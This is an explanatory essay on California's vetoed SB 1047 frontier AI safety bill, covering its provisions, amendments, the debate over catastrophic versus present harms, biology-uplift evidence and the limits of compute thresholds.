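# The arguments for and against SB 1047, California's vetoed frontier AI safety bill

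## What the final bill required

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill about catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. It would have required the companies that train the largest models to write and publish a safety plan, test each model before release, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care that no model helped cause a disaster such as a biological attack. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from his office, lists three advocacy groups as sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Senate passed an early version 32–1 in May. After heavy amendment, the Assembly passed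 the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the amended text 30–9 the next day, according to the log in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and the legislature did not override the veto. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, and also that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He accepted that California cannot wait for a catastrophe before acting, called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences, and said a California-only law "may well be warranted" if it is based on evidence.

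Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a successor by the same senator. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). It also protects whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, and the law contains no duty of reasonable care.

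### Who was covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled text sent to Newsom, placed most of its duties on the developer of a "covered model". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations (the arithmetic steps of training, often written FLOP) and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer estimated the cost, and the estimate had to be reasonable. Winston & Strawn's *Navigating California's SB 1047* (2024) flagged this arrangement as a possible transparency problem.

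The one other way to become a developer was to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further to adjust its weights, or numerical parameters. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and took on the duties for it. A startup that spent $2 million adapting another company's covered model would not have become a developer.

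From 2027, California's existing Government Operations Agency would have had to update both operation counts every year. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have been adjusted only for inflation. Even if the agency had cut the main count from 10^26 to 10^25, a model with $60 million of training compute would still have fallen outside the bill.

A developer also had to consider "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies of the model, copies changed without fine-tuning (by stripping out safeguards, for instance), and copies combined with other software. Smaller fine-tunes were meant to be included too, but the clause on them covers copies fine-tuned with up to 3×10^25 operations at a cost that "exceeds" $10 million. Read literally, this means a $1 million fine-tune is neither a covered model nor a derivative. Commentators did not read it that way. In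 *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi took the usual view that the original developer remained responsible for fine-tunes below the threshold. A court might well have agreed, since the act required courts to construe it liberally, but the wording leaves the question open.

The bill placed fewer duties on companies that rent out very large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the company had to establish who the customer was and whether they meant to train one. It also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's models.

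### What counted as a critical harm

Nearly every duty referred back to "critical harm", which a covered model or derivative had to have caused or "materially enabled". There were four kinds:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for;
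- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties", and its weapons category had no alternative threshold based on the dollar value of damage. A chemical attack that ruined a port but killed nobody would have had to qualify under the last, open-ended category.

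Three exclusions narrowed the definition of critical harm. Harm from information did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably get the same information from a source other than a covered model. Harm from a covered model combined with other software did not count if the model did not materially contribute to what the software could do. Harm also did not count if the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model neither caused nor materially enabled it. The last amendments added the words "ordinary person" to the first exclusion. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, writing as counsel to one of the sponsors, gave the example of obscure virology papers that only an expert could assemble into a weapon. Although each paper is public, harm from a model that assembled them would still count.

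### Duties before training and before release

Before training began, the developer had to have cybersecurity adequate to prevent theft and misuse of the model, including by sophisticated attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting training and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

The centrepiece was the safety and security protocol, a written plan with prescribed contents. The protocol had to:

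- set out protections that would, if they worked, satisfy the duty of reasonable care;
- state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them;
- identify a testing procedure for the risk of critical harm, and explain how the tests dealt with later modifications of the model;
- describe when the developer would order a full shutdown, and how it could change the plan.

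The bill required the developer to name senior staff responsible for following the plan, review the plan every year, and publish it. The developer could black out only as much as was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the Attorney General could ask for the full version. The state would not write the plan or approve it in advance.

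More duties applied before a developer released a model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. A company that kept a model private but used it in its own business would therefore have owed them too. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records of the tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and, as far as reasonably possible, to make sure that people could trace actions by the model back to it.

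The bill's only outright prohibition barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Because the test was based on risk rather than capability, a developer could lawfully release a model able to help with a cyberattack if safeguards reduced the risk to a reasonable level. The bill did not set a numerical threshold for reasonable risk.

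After a model's release, the bill required the developer to have an independent auditor examine its compliance each year and to publish the auditor's report with the same limited redactions. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of the first release and every year after that. The statement had to include an assessment of the risk that the protocol might be inadequate even if followed.

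The bill required developers to report an AI safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts that made it reasonable to believe one had occurred. An incident was any of the following events, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm: a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of controls, or unauthorised use to cause such a harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, could be reportable even if no one had been hurt.

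Developers also could not stop employees from taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish employees who did. This protection was broader than the rest of the bill because it also covered warnings about models below the thresholds.

### Enforcement

Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaching the safety duties. People injured by a model could not sue under the bill, but they kept any claims they had under other laws. Employees could ask a court for an injunction if their employer silenced or punished them, which was the bill's only private remedy.

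When deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have had to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of other developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. These considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could have followed its own protocol fully and still lost the case.

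For a first violation, the civil penalty could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for any later one, up to 30 percent. It was available only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. That condition did not apply to injunctions, damages, punitive damages or legal fees, which the bill listed separately.

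A developer that spent $150 million on training compute would face a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of that cost, or $15 million, for a first violation that led to property damage. A second such violation would carry a penalty of up to 30 percent, or $45 million. Both percentages apply only to the cost of compute, not to salaries or data. The maximum first penalty would equal 3 percent of the damage from a cyberattack that just reached the bill's $500 million damage threshold for a critical harm. A court could also award damages, which the bill did not cap. If the same developer never wrote a protocol and the Attorney General found out before anything went wrong, there would be no civil penalty unless the omission was itself an imminent threat. The natural remedy would be a court order to comply.

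Under the final bill, the state could seek an injunction before critical harm was imminent, and the harm that allowed it to seek penalties did not have to be critical. Early injunctions would still have been hard to get because, as Calvin points out, California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Even Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which usefully corrected other errors about the text, wrongly stated that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred.

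### How the text changed

Much of what people said about SB 1047 concerns versions that had been replaced by the time of the vote. The most useful version to compare with the final bill is the one from June 2024, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) sets out. Most of the differences come from amendments that Wiener announced on 15 August, many of them along lines that the AI company Anthropic had suggested.

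| | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| False compliance papers | Penalty of perjury | Existing law on false documents |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board approving its rules |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new developer | 3×10^25 operations, at any cost | 3×10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
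| Base for the 10 and 30 percent caps | Development cost, excluding labour | Training compute cost |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Brookings quotes the earlier text as saying that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". But the phrase was unfamiliar, whereas reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, which courts have long applied. People disagree about whether the change greatly weakened the bill.

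Amendments also changed which remedies required harm or an imminent threat. According to the committee's June summary, the requirement applied to court orders and damages but not to civil penalties. By August, it applied to civil penalties instead, and courts could issue injunctions without it.

Warnings that developers could go to prison persisted after the provisions behind them had been removed. In the summer of 2024 the startup accelerator Y Combinator organised a letter saying that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported. Wiener called this "categorically false", although the bill did then put compliance papers under penalty of perjury. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was closer to the bill's text in a16z's *SB 1047 what you need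 to know with Anjney Midha*, which warned of jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new Frontier Model Division. Perjury in California requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false, so an honest failure to foresee misuse would not have qualified even then. Neither warning applied to the final bill, which had dropped the division and the perjury clause and created no new criminal liability. A developer that overlooked a route to misuse faced a civil suit at worst, and would lose it only if the oversight showed a lack of reasonable care.

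### When the duties would have started

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists the bill as non-urgent, and non-urgent bills in California take effect on the following 1 January. The duties before training and before release, the ban and the 72-hour reports would therefore have applied from 1 January 2025. Percentage penalties covered only violations on or after 1 January 2026, so for the first year the state would have had to rely on injunctions and damages. Yearly audits would also have begun on 1 January 2026, but the agency's binding rules for auditors were not due until 1 January 2027, along with its first update of the operation counts and its first guidance on preventing unreasonable risk. In the first round of audits, auditors in a profession that hardly existed yet could have had only "best practices" to follow.

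## Whether to legislate for catastrophes or for harms already happening

When the legislature voted on SB 1047, nobody was known to have used an AI model to cause a critical harm as the bill defined it. But people were already using AI to make pornographic fakes of real women and girls, write false product reviews and imitate relatives' voices in phone scams. Many critics concluded that California was legislating for the wrong dangers.

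Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, pressed this objection hardest. In *Time*, Ng argued that legislators should regulate applications of AI and leave the general-purpose technology alone, much as they regulate blenders but not the electric motors inside them. Ng's examples of applications to regulate were non-consensual deepfake pornography and fake reviews. An earlier letter, *Blenders Versus Bombs*, gave healthcare as an example of a risky application. In a mid-2024 newsletter, *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance*, Ng also called for watermarking standards and more investment in safety research and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Ng therefore supported looking for dangers in the models themselves and objected only to making developers legally responsible for what they found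 or missed.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued in a letter to Wiener that the bill was "heavily skewed" toward hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs.

"Existential" was the wrong word for the final text, whose damage threshold of $500 million is far short of human extinction. Wiener said the bill was about risks such as new pathogens and attacks on the power grid, not what he called "Terminator" risks. But Lofgren had some basis for the connection, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis in June had praised the bill as a response to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction".

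### High-risk settings

Newsom made a different complaint in his veto message, that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

This is a fair description of the bill, because its duties depended on the model rather than the use. The bill would not have applied to a hospital that used a small model to decide which patients to treat first, even if the model's mistakes killed people. A company that used a covered model only to summarise emails would have owed all of the bill's duties.

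Newsom's test works well for discrimination or medical error but badly for weapons. Someone seeking help with a pathogen would probably ask a general-purpose assistant at home, a setting that none of his three criteria describes. A rule for hospitals and banks would therefore have missed most of the harms SB 1047 addressed, while the bill itself did not cover the harms that arise in those institutions.

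### Why supporters would not wait

Supporters mainly replied that a legislature can pass a law after the first deepfake scandals and still protect later victims, but if the first catastrophe kills thousands of people, a law passed afterward comes too late for most of those it was meant to save. The Assembly committee quoted the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, as saying that a government that waits for concrete harms from frontier AI will almost certainly regulate too late.

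Four professors, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, made the same case to Newsom and legislative leaders. In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain but judged them "probable and significant enough" to require safety testing and basic precautions. They thought some could emerge within years rather than decades.

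Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so the two sides were closer than the veto suggests. That agreement leaves open how much evidence the legislature should have first. Critics can argue that warning signs will appear before a catastrophe, in laboratory tests or smaller incidents, and that the legislature should act on those. Supporters can reasonably answer that the bill's testing and incident reports would have produced such warnings.

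The professors also wrote that if the risks are science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for mitigating them. This argument is weaker, because a company has to pay for plans, tests and auditors whether or not the danger is real.

The bill's ban on release applied only where a risk was unreasonable, but its requirements for a safety protocol, tests and a yearly audit applied to every covered model, including one that turned out to be harmless. The reply that the bill affected only models posing an unreasonable risk is therefore only partly true.

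### Whether one aim crowded out the other

Wiener also denied that California had to choose. "You can't do everything in one bill," he told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that Congress often combines proposals into one package, whereas California's legislature considers them one at a time. The session had begun with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still pending in August.

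The bills Newsom signed allow a rough test of this. On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California reported in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) that he had signed 17 AI bills in the previous 30 days, although the announcement lists 18.

| Subject | Bills signed in September 2024 |
|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes and AI-made child abuse images | AB 1831, SB 926, SB 981, SB 1381 |
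| Election deepfakes and political advertising | AB 2355, AB 2655, AB 2839 |
| Digital copies of performers and of the dead | AB 1836, AB 2602 |
| Labelling of AI content, disclosure of training data | SB 942, AB 2013 |
| Health care and health insurance | AB 3030, SB 1120 |
| Schools | AB 2876, SB 1288 |
| Privacy | AB 1008 |
| A common legal definition of AI | AB 2885 |
| The state's own use of AI, threats to infrastructure | SB 896 |

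Two of the laws on this list do what Ng asked for. SB 926 made it a crime to distribute certain sexually explicit fakes of identifiable people, and SB 942 required AI companies to mark what their systems generate and offer tools for detecting it. SB 1120 is the kind of law Newsom called for in his complaint, since it governs how health insurers use AI to decide whether care is necessary. The legislature passed all of these while it was also considering SB 1047.

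The 18 signed bills left gaps. None is specifically about fraud, though fraud was already illegal. Wiener's letter to Lofgren named nine pending bills on present harms, and only five of them appear among those signed. Two of the missing four dealt with intimate deepfakes and child abuse images, and other signed bills included much of what they proposed. Nothing replaced AB 2930, which would have required impact assessments for automated decision tools and was the main answer to Lofgren's point about discrimination.

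Blaming SB 1047 for that would require more evidence. Wiener supported the other bills, and told Lofgren that several of the technology companies fighting SB 1047 were also fighting some or all of them. We can't tell from a list of signed bills what legislators might have drafted with more time, so some crowding out is possible, but any effect was too small to stop a large package on present harms.

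The next session's laws support the same conclusion. Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced a set of laws on child safety and technology. Lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used the chatbot service Character.AI had made the issue more urgent. One of the laws stops people who develop, alter or use AI from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

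### What "speculative" means

Critics called the bill's dangers speculative, hypothetical or theoretical. These words can mean at least three things: that a danger has not happened yet, that it is improbable, or that there is no known mechanism by which it could happen. Each claim needs different evidence, and an argument for one is often mistaken for an argument for another.

The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the industry group NetChoice and seven other organisations, called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots) to cause mass casualties. That was true, but it justifies a veto only if the state can safely wait for the first case, and Newsom rejected that assumption. The claim is also weaker now for cyberattacks, since people have used AI in real hacking and the remaining doubt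 is about the scale of such attacks.

The NetChoice letter also cited research concluding that language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills and so pose no existential threat. But to help a person build a weapon, a model only needs to supply knowledge the person lacks, which does not require it to teach itself anything. At most, the research is relevant to the category of critical harm in which a model acts with little human oversight.

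Ng's argument depends on the strongest version of the claim about mechanism. After the veto, he wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* of "speculative risks that have little basis in science" and of laws based on science fiction. If that were right, there would be nothing for a safety test to find. This is the most ambitious of the three claims and also the easiest to check, because researchers don't have to wait for an attack to measure whether a model helps people do dangerous work.

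Lofgren's argument depends on catastrophes being unlikely. A rare event can do more expected damage than a common one, so a legislature can't decide which harm deserves more effort just from the fact that discrimination happens today and a biological attack with AI help has not yet happened. Neither Lofgren nor the bill's supporters give a numerical estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

In his veto message, Newsom granted that the threat of catastrophe could be real, but he asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do before the state decided whom to regulate. The same day, he signed SB 896, which orders a study of AI threats to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. Newsom and Wiener disagreed about whether the state should study the risks before imposing binding duties or do both at once.

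### Later evidence from biology

Biological weapons are the best test of the claim about mechanism, because they featured heavily in the debate and the evidence is much better now than in 2024. At the time, Wiener relied on expert testimony, press reports and warnings from the AI companies. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that Anthropic expected serious misuse could become possible in "as little as 1-3 years".

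The largest experiment so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, and the people who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

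Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. Participants with AI did better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding compared with 55 percent, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further through nearly every task, even when they did not finish. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

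People can easily read too much into the headline result. So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. Experts and forecasters surveyed beforehand had expected 27 percent to finish with AI and 12 percent without it, so they overestimated both the novices and the models. However, the trial spared participants the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

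The trial is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is not evidence that AI gives no help, and it does not cover trained people.

For newer models, the main evidence comes from developers' reports about their own products. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people make known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains it in terms of replacing the rare experts needed to make them.

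In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, the higher threshold. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 also put that model above CB-1. The company's strongest models have come closer to CB-2. Anthropic wrote that the CB-2 judgement for Mythos 5 was "much less clear" than before, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the model's release in two forms, one with strong biology safeguards for everyone and one for organisations that apply for access.

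Outsiders doubt how firm these judgements are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November verdict but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. In August, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had objected that the company narrowed its definition of the higher threshold to replacing scarce expertise, leaving out other ways a model might help. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the conclusion rested mostly on exercises in which people tried to get useful help from the model and did not get enough.

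"Treats as having" describes a precaution, which a company can take without proof that anyone could build a weapon with the model's help. Even so, the claim that there is no known mechanism has become very hard to defend. Ng could still make the separate argument that the danger is improbable, especially with safeguards in place, but he would need to support it with an estimate of the probability.

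### How much depends on the probability

An example with invented figures shows why the probability of a catastrophe matters. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, counting deaths as well as damage, and a law like SB 1047 would prevent one in ten such catastrophes and cost developers a total of $20 million a year. The law's expected yearly benefit is then the yearly probability of a catastrophe × $100 billion × 0.1.

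| Yearly probability without the law | Expected yearly loss | Loss the law prevents | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 million | $1 million | −$19 million |
| 0.1% | $100 million | $10 million | −$10 million |
| 1% | $1 billion | $100 million | +$80 million |

The law breaks even at a probability of 0.2 percent a year, or one catastrophe in 500 years. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one thinks a catastrophe is a hundred times as likely as the other does. The biology trial cannot settle this disagreement, because the yearly probability also depends on how many people try, what materials they can get and how well safeguards hold.

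The break-even probability also changes with the other assumptions. If the law prevented one catastrophe in a hundred, the probability would rise to 2 percent, above the range in the table. If the catastrophe did $500 million of damage, the bill's minimum, the probability would rise to 40 percent. The economic case for such a law therefore depends on preventing disasters far larger than the smallest ones it covers.

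The same arithmetic applies to present harms. A law that reliably prevented $50 million of fraud a year would do half as much good as the catastrophe law if the probability is 1 percent, and 50 times as much if it is 0.01 percent. This comparison settles which law to pass only if the state can pass just one. California's record suggests it can pass both, in which case each law only needs to be worth its own cost.

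Uncertainty about the probability can support the case for the law as well as the case against it. If a legislator gave the three probabilities in the table equal weight, the average would be 0.37 percent. The law would then pass the test even though it fails at two of the three, because the highest figure accounts for nearly all of the average. A critic can fairly reply that one alarming guess could justify almost any precaution this way, and that the high figure needs evidence before it gets a third of the weight.

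## Whether training compute and cost identify the dangerous models

A legislature that wants to prevent rare disasters has to decide which models its law will cover before those models exist and can be tested. SB 1047 used the number of operations in training and their cost as proxies for danger. Newsom's main argument for his veto was that these were the wrong proxies.

### Why legislators chose compute

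President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required developers to report to the federal government if they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had reached that threshold when the California legislature voted, so the bill was written for the next generation of models.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued for a threshold of this kind. Models had become more capable as training runs grew, and many of the capabilities they gained, such as automated hacking, can do harm as well as good. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the planned running time. An outsider can check the estimate against the size of the computing cluster. A high threshold also exempts small developers, who cannot afford such large training runs.

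Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use training compute only as a first filter, to identify models that deserved a closer look. They advised regulators to update the compute threshold and use other measures alongside it.

SB 1047 came fairly close to this design, since crossing the threshold would have required paperwork and tests but would not in itself have stopped a release. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would have spent time and money on compliance, while the developer of a dangerous model below it would have had none of these duties. Critics often objected to the burden on harmless models, but missing a dangerous one is worse for a law meant to prevent catastrophes.

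Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the second kind would be common. Better data and training methods increasingly let small models outperform much larger ones from a year or two before, so the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Hooker expected fixed thresholds to fail and preferred ones that moved with the field, combined with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler also call compute an imperfect proxy, but they disagree with Hooker about whether it is good enough to decide which models are examined at all.

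As introduced in February 2024, the bill partly addressed Hooker's objection by also covering models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers would have found this test harder to apply than a count of operations, and Wiener replaced it with the cost test. The change made the final bill easier to follow, but left it with no way to cover a model that reached that performance with less compute.

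### What 10^26 operations cost

Because a model had to pass both tests, the bill's real scope depended on the price of computing. The conversion takes four steps:

1. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2024, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision then usual for training.
2. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent utilisation, each delivers about 4×10^14 useful operations a second.
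3. Dividing 10^26 by that rate gives 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
4. Dividing $100 million by 69 million hours gives $1.44. If renting a chip costs more than that per hour, a run of 10^26 operations passes the cost test.

Real figures from 2024 are close to these. Meta reported that its Llama 3.1 405B model took 3.8×10^25 operations and 30.84 million H100-hours. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 81 million H100-hours. The Chinese company DeepSeek assumed a price of $2 an hour for a similar chip when it estimated the cost of its V3 model that December, though large cloud providers charged more. The last row of the table is for Nvidia's newer B200 chip, which is rated at about 2.25×10^15 operations a second, with utilisation still at 40 percent.

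| Basis | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Hourly price that brings the cost to $100 million | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures for the H100 | 69 million | $1.44 | $139 million | $278 million |
| Meta's reported hours | 81 million | $1.23 | $162 million | $325 million |
| B200 | 31 million | $3.24 | $62 million | $123 million |

In 2024, almost any model that passed the operations test would have passed the cost test too. That is less certain in 2026, because a model trained on B200s that barely passed the operations test would pass the cost test at $4 an hour but not at $2. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects, in its median scenario, that the compute in the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold a year while spending on hardware grows about threefold. At those rates, each dollar buys roughly 1.5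 times as much compute every year. If rental prices followed that trend for two years, the $139 million run would cost about $59 million. This probably overstates the fall, since some of the growth comes from longer runs, and rental prices also rise when chips are scarce.

Numerical precision also affects which models the bill would have covered. The bill counted every "integer or floating-point" operation alike, but chips perform low-precision operations faster. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, says that halving the precision usually makes older chips twice as fast and Nvidia's newer Rubin 4.4 times as fast. If the speed doubled, the H100 run in the table's first row would cost $69 million at $2 an hour and fall outside the bill, even though it would involve the same number of operations.

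### How capability escapes the measure

The most general problem is that algorithms keep improving. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks from different years on a single scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when the legislature voted would take about 1.7×10^25 a year later and 2.8×10^24 after two years. Over those two years, its cost at 2024 prices would fall from $139 million to less than $4 million. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026 would match one that needed 3.6×10^27 in 2024.

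The calculation may overstate how much small developers gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Someone with $4 million might therefore get much less than the full 36-fold gain. But the threshold fails even if the gain is only tenfold, because 10^25 operations is still far below it.

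Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, adds capability after pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the company's o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149. The scores came from different test set-ups, so small gaps mean little.

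A law can also count the compute used in these later stages. SB 53 adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. A model with 8×10^25 operations of pretraining and 4×10^25 of reinforcement learning is therefore above SB 53's threshold of 10^26. SB 1047 did not explicitly say to add the stages together. A court would probably have counted both if one company did them. If a second company had taken over after pretraining, the model might not have been covered, because the bill's fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already covered.

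Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model to improve much smaller models from other companies. The smaller model's training compute does not include the operations used to train the larger one. The smaller model also would not have been a covered model derivative under SB 1047, since each kind of derivative was a copy of a covered model. The bill would have required the safety protocol to address the chance that someone would use a model to create "another covered model", but a distilled model below the thresholds would not have qualified. The developer of the larger model might still have been responsible if its model "materially enabled" the harm, but that would have been hard to prove.

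Finally, people can use more compute when they run a model. Running a model on a problem 1,000 times and keeping the best answer takes 1,000 times as much computing as running it once, but doesn't change the model's training compute. Reasoning models also use compute at this stage to write out long chains of working before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index of capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. This acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

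### Too many models or too few

Early forecasts suggested the opposite problem, that a fixed threshold would soon cover too many models. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It projected that about 30 notable models would exceed that threshold by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its median projection for 2030 was 235 models, with a range of 61 to 528. It counted each large training run once, even if a company made several versions of the model from it.

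Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected 45 to 148 models to exceed 10^26 operations of training compute by the end of 2028. They also tried a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far, which captured a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

Such counts indicate how much work a regulator would have, but not how many of the models are dangerous. A count of 200 would be worrying only if most of those models were harmless or the state could not handle the paperwork. The counts also do not apply directly to SB 1047, because none of them includes the bill's $100 million cost test.

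Evidence of the opposite error became much stronger in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress and says that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high. Forecasters rely on such estimates, so their counts may also be too high.

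According to backslashN, an Anthropic employee clarified that the figures include training after the first stage, so uncounted reinforcement learning isn't the explanation either. These models would therefore have fallen outside SB 1047 on any reading, and they are also below SB 53's threshold.

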